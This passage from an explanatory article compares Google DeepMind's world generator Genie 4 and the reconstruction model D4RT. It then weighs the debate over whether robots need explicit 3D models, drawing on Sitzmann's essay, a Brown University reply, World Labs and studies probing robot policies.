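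### Genie 4

On 27 October 2026, in *Genie 4*, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced a system that does predict. Raia Hadsell is also one of D4RT's authors. Genie 4 generates a world with sound from a written description or an image, and the user can explore and change it in real time. For example, someone could describe a pond with a swan, walk around it and then ask for snow. Only selected testers had access at launch (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*), but Google has since begun to open it to subscribers.

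Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page lists limits that are almost the opposite of D4RT's. Genie 4 can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy, whereas D4RT works only from footage of an existing scene. Objects in Genie 4 can shift or drift, especially later in a session, which lasts about a minute. Genie 4 also outputs pictures and sound, so a program that needs the distance to an object has to estimate it from the pictures.

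The page describes an early robotics experiment in which Gemini 4 Argon writes a multi-step plan and passes the steps as captions to Genie 4, which shows them being carried out, but it gives no success rates. It also calls the ability to explore unlimited realistic environments "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI", and Le Moing and Sajjadi describe D4RT in similar terms. Google DeepMind is evidently pursuing both reconstruction and generation, but neither announcement explains how they would be combined.

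### Whether machines need explicit 3D

Some researchers doubt that reconstruction will be part of the answer. Vincent Sitzmann, who leads a research group at MIT, has argued in an essay that "computer vision as we know it is about to go away". Woods (2026) quotes the essay and interviews him about it in *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*. The essay's title refers to the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise.

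Sitzmann thinks researchers are still adapting models to narrow tasks such as point tracking and 3D reconstruction, while world models skip these intermediate steps and solve a far more general problem. On this view, D4RT does its job very well but will soon be unnecessary. He also considers hand-written physics simulators unworkable and sees video models as the first glimpse of a universal simulator learned from data.

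Sitzmann acknowledges that "pixels don't control a robot," and he compares current video models to goldfish because a mountain may vanish or change shape when the player turns away and back. His group's Large Video Planner generates a video of a hand picking up a mug, then tracks the hand and transfers its path to a robot. This brings back tracking as an intermediate step, though Sitzmann considers the project only a beginning.

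*The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026), a reply from a computer vision lab at Brown University, rejects the idea that 3D is a human invention like a grammar rule. It argues that objects really have positions and shapes, so reconstructing them is a form of measurement, just as doctors treat a CT scan as raw data even though a computer reconstructs it from X-rays. The essay concedes that robots may manage navigation and simple picking and placing without explicit 3D, but argues that single-camera video contains too little information about contact to teach a robot to use its hands as apes do. That argument supports using touch sensors as much as it supports using D4RT, whose only input is also single-camera video.

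The essay also argues that models can learn from less data when it is 3D. DUSt3R and VGGT trained on 8 to 20 million pairs of images and point clouds, while the robot world model DreamDojo used 44,000 hours of video, or about 3.8 billion frames at 24 frames per second. The comparison is shaky because predicting what happens next is a different task from measuring what is there. DUSt3R and VGGT also benefited from earlier training on 2D images, as a note in the essay acknowledges, and D4RT depends heavily on its pretraining on unlabelled video. Networks evidently learn a lot from plain video that is useful for geometry, which is a point in Sitzmann's favour.

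World Labs, which has a commercial interest in 3D models, makes a more practical case for them. It argues that images alone can't be trusted for designing a building or training a robot, because a generated city can look flawless from a drone but fail when someone tries to drive through it. The company acknowledges that detailed 3D data is orders of magnitude scarcer than video. World Labs' *3d as code* adds that people and machines both need 3D models to share designs. This would remain true even if robots could do without them.

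*4D-WAM* (2026) compares the internal features of a video-based robot model with those of a network trained for 4D reconstruction. In most layers the features were unrelated or negatively correlated, but their changes from one frame to the next matched much better. The video model may therefore represent motion in a similar way to the reconstruction network but shape in a different form. The mismatch doesn't prove that the video model lacks information about shape.

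Xie and colleagues tested more directly whether a policy contains geometry that a decoder can read. They froze π0.5, which had learned from images and actions, and trained only the query decoder. The decoder's answers were far worse than when the policy had also trained on the queries. The two video-based models in their table also did badly on the real robot, particularly when objects were not where they had been in the demonstrations. This is weak evidence about explicit 3D, because plain π0.5 beat both models without any queries and one of them, X-WAM, predicts depth. The gains that π0 and π0.5 made from training on queries are better evidence. They support the Brown essay's view that 3D data helps robots learn, but they don't show that a robot needs to run a model like D4RT, because the decoder was removed before the robot moved.
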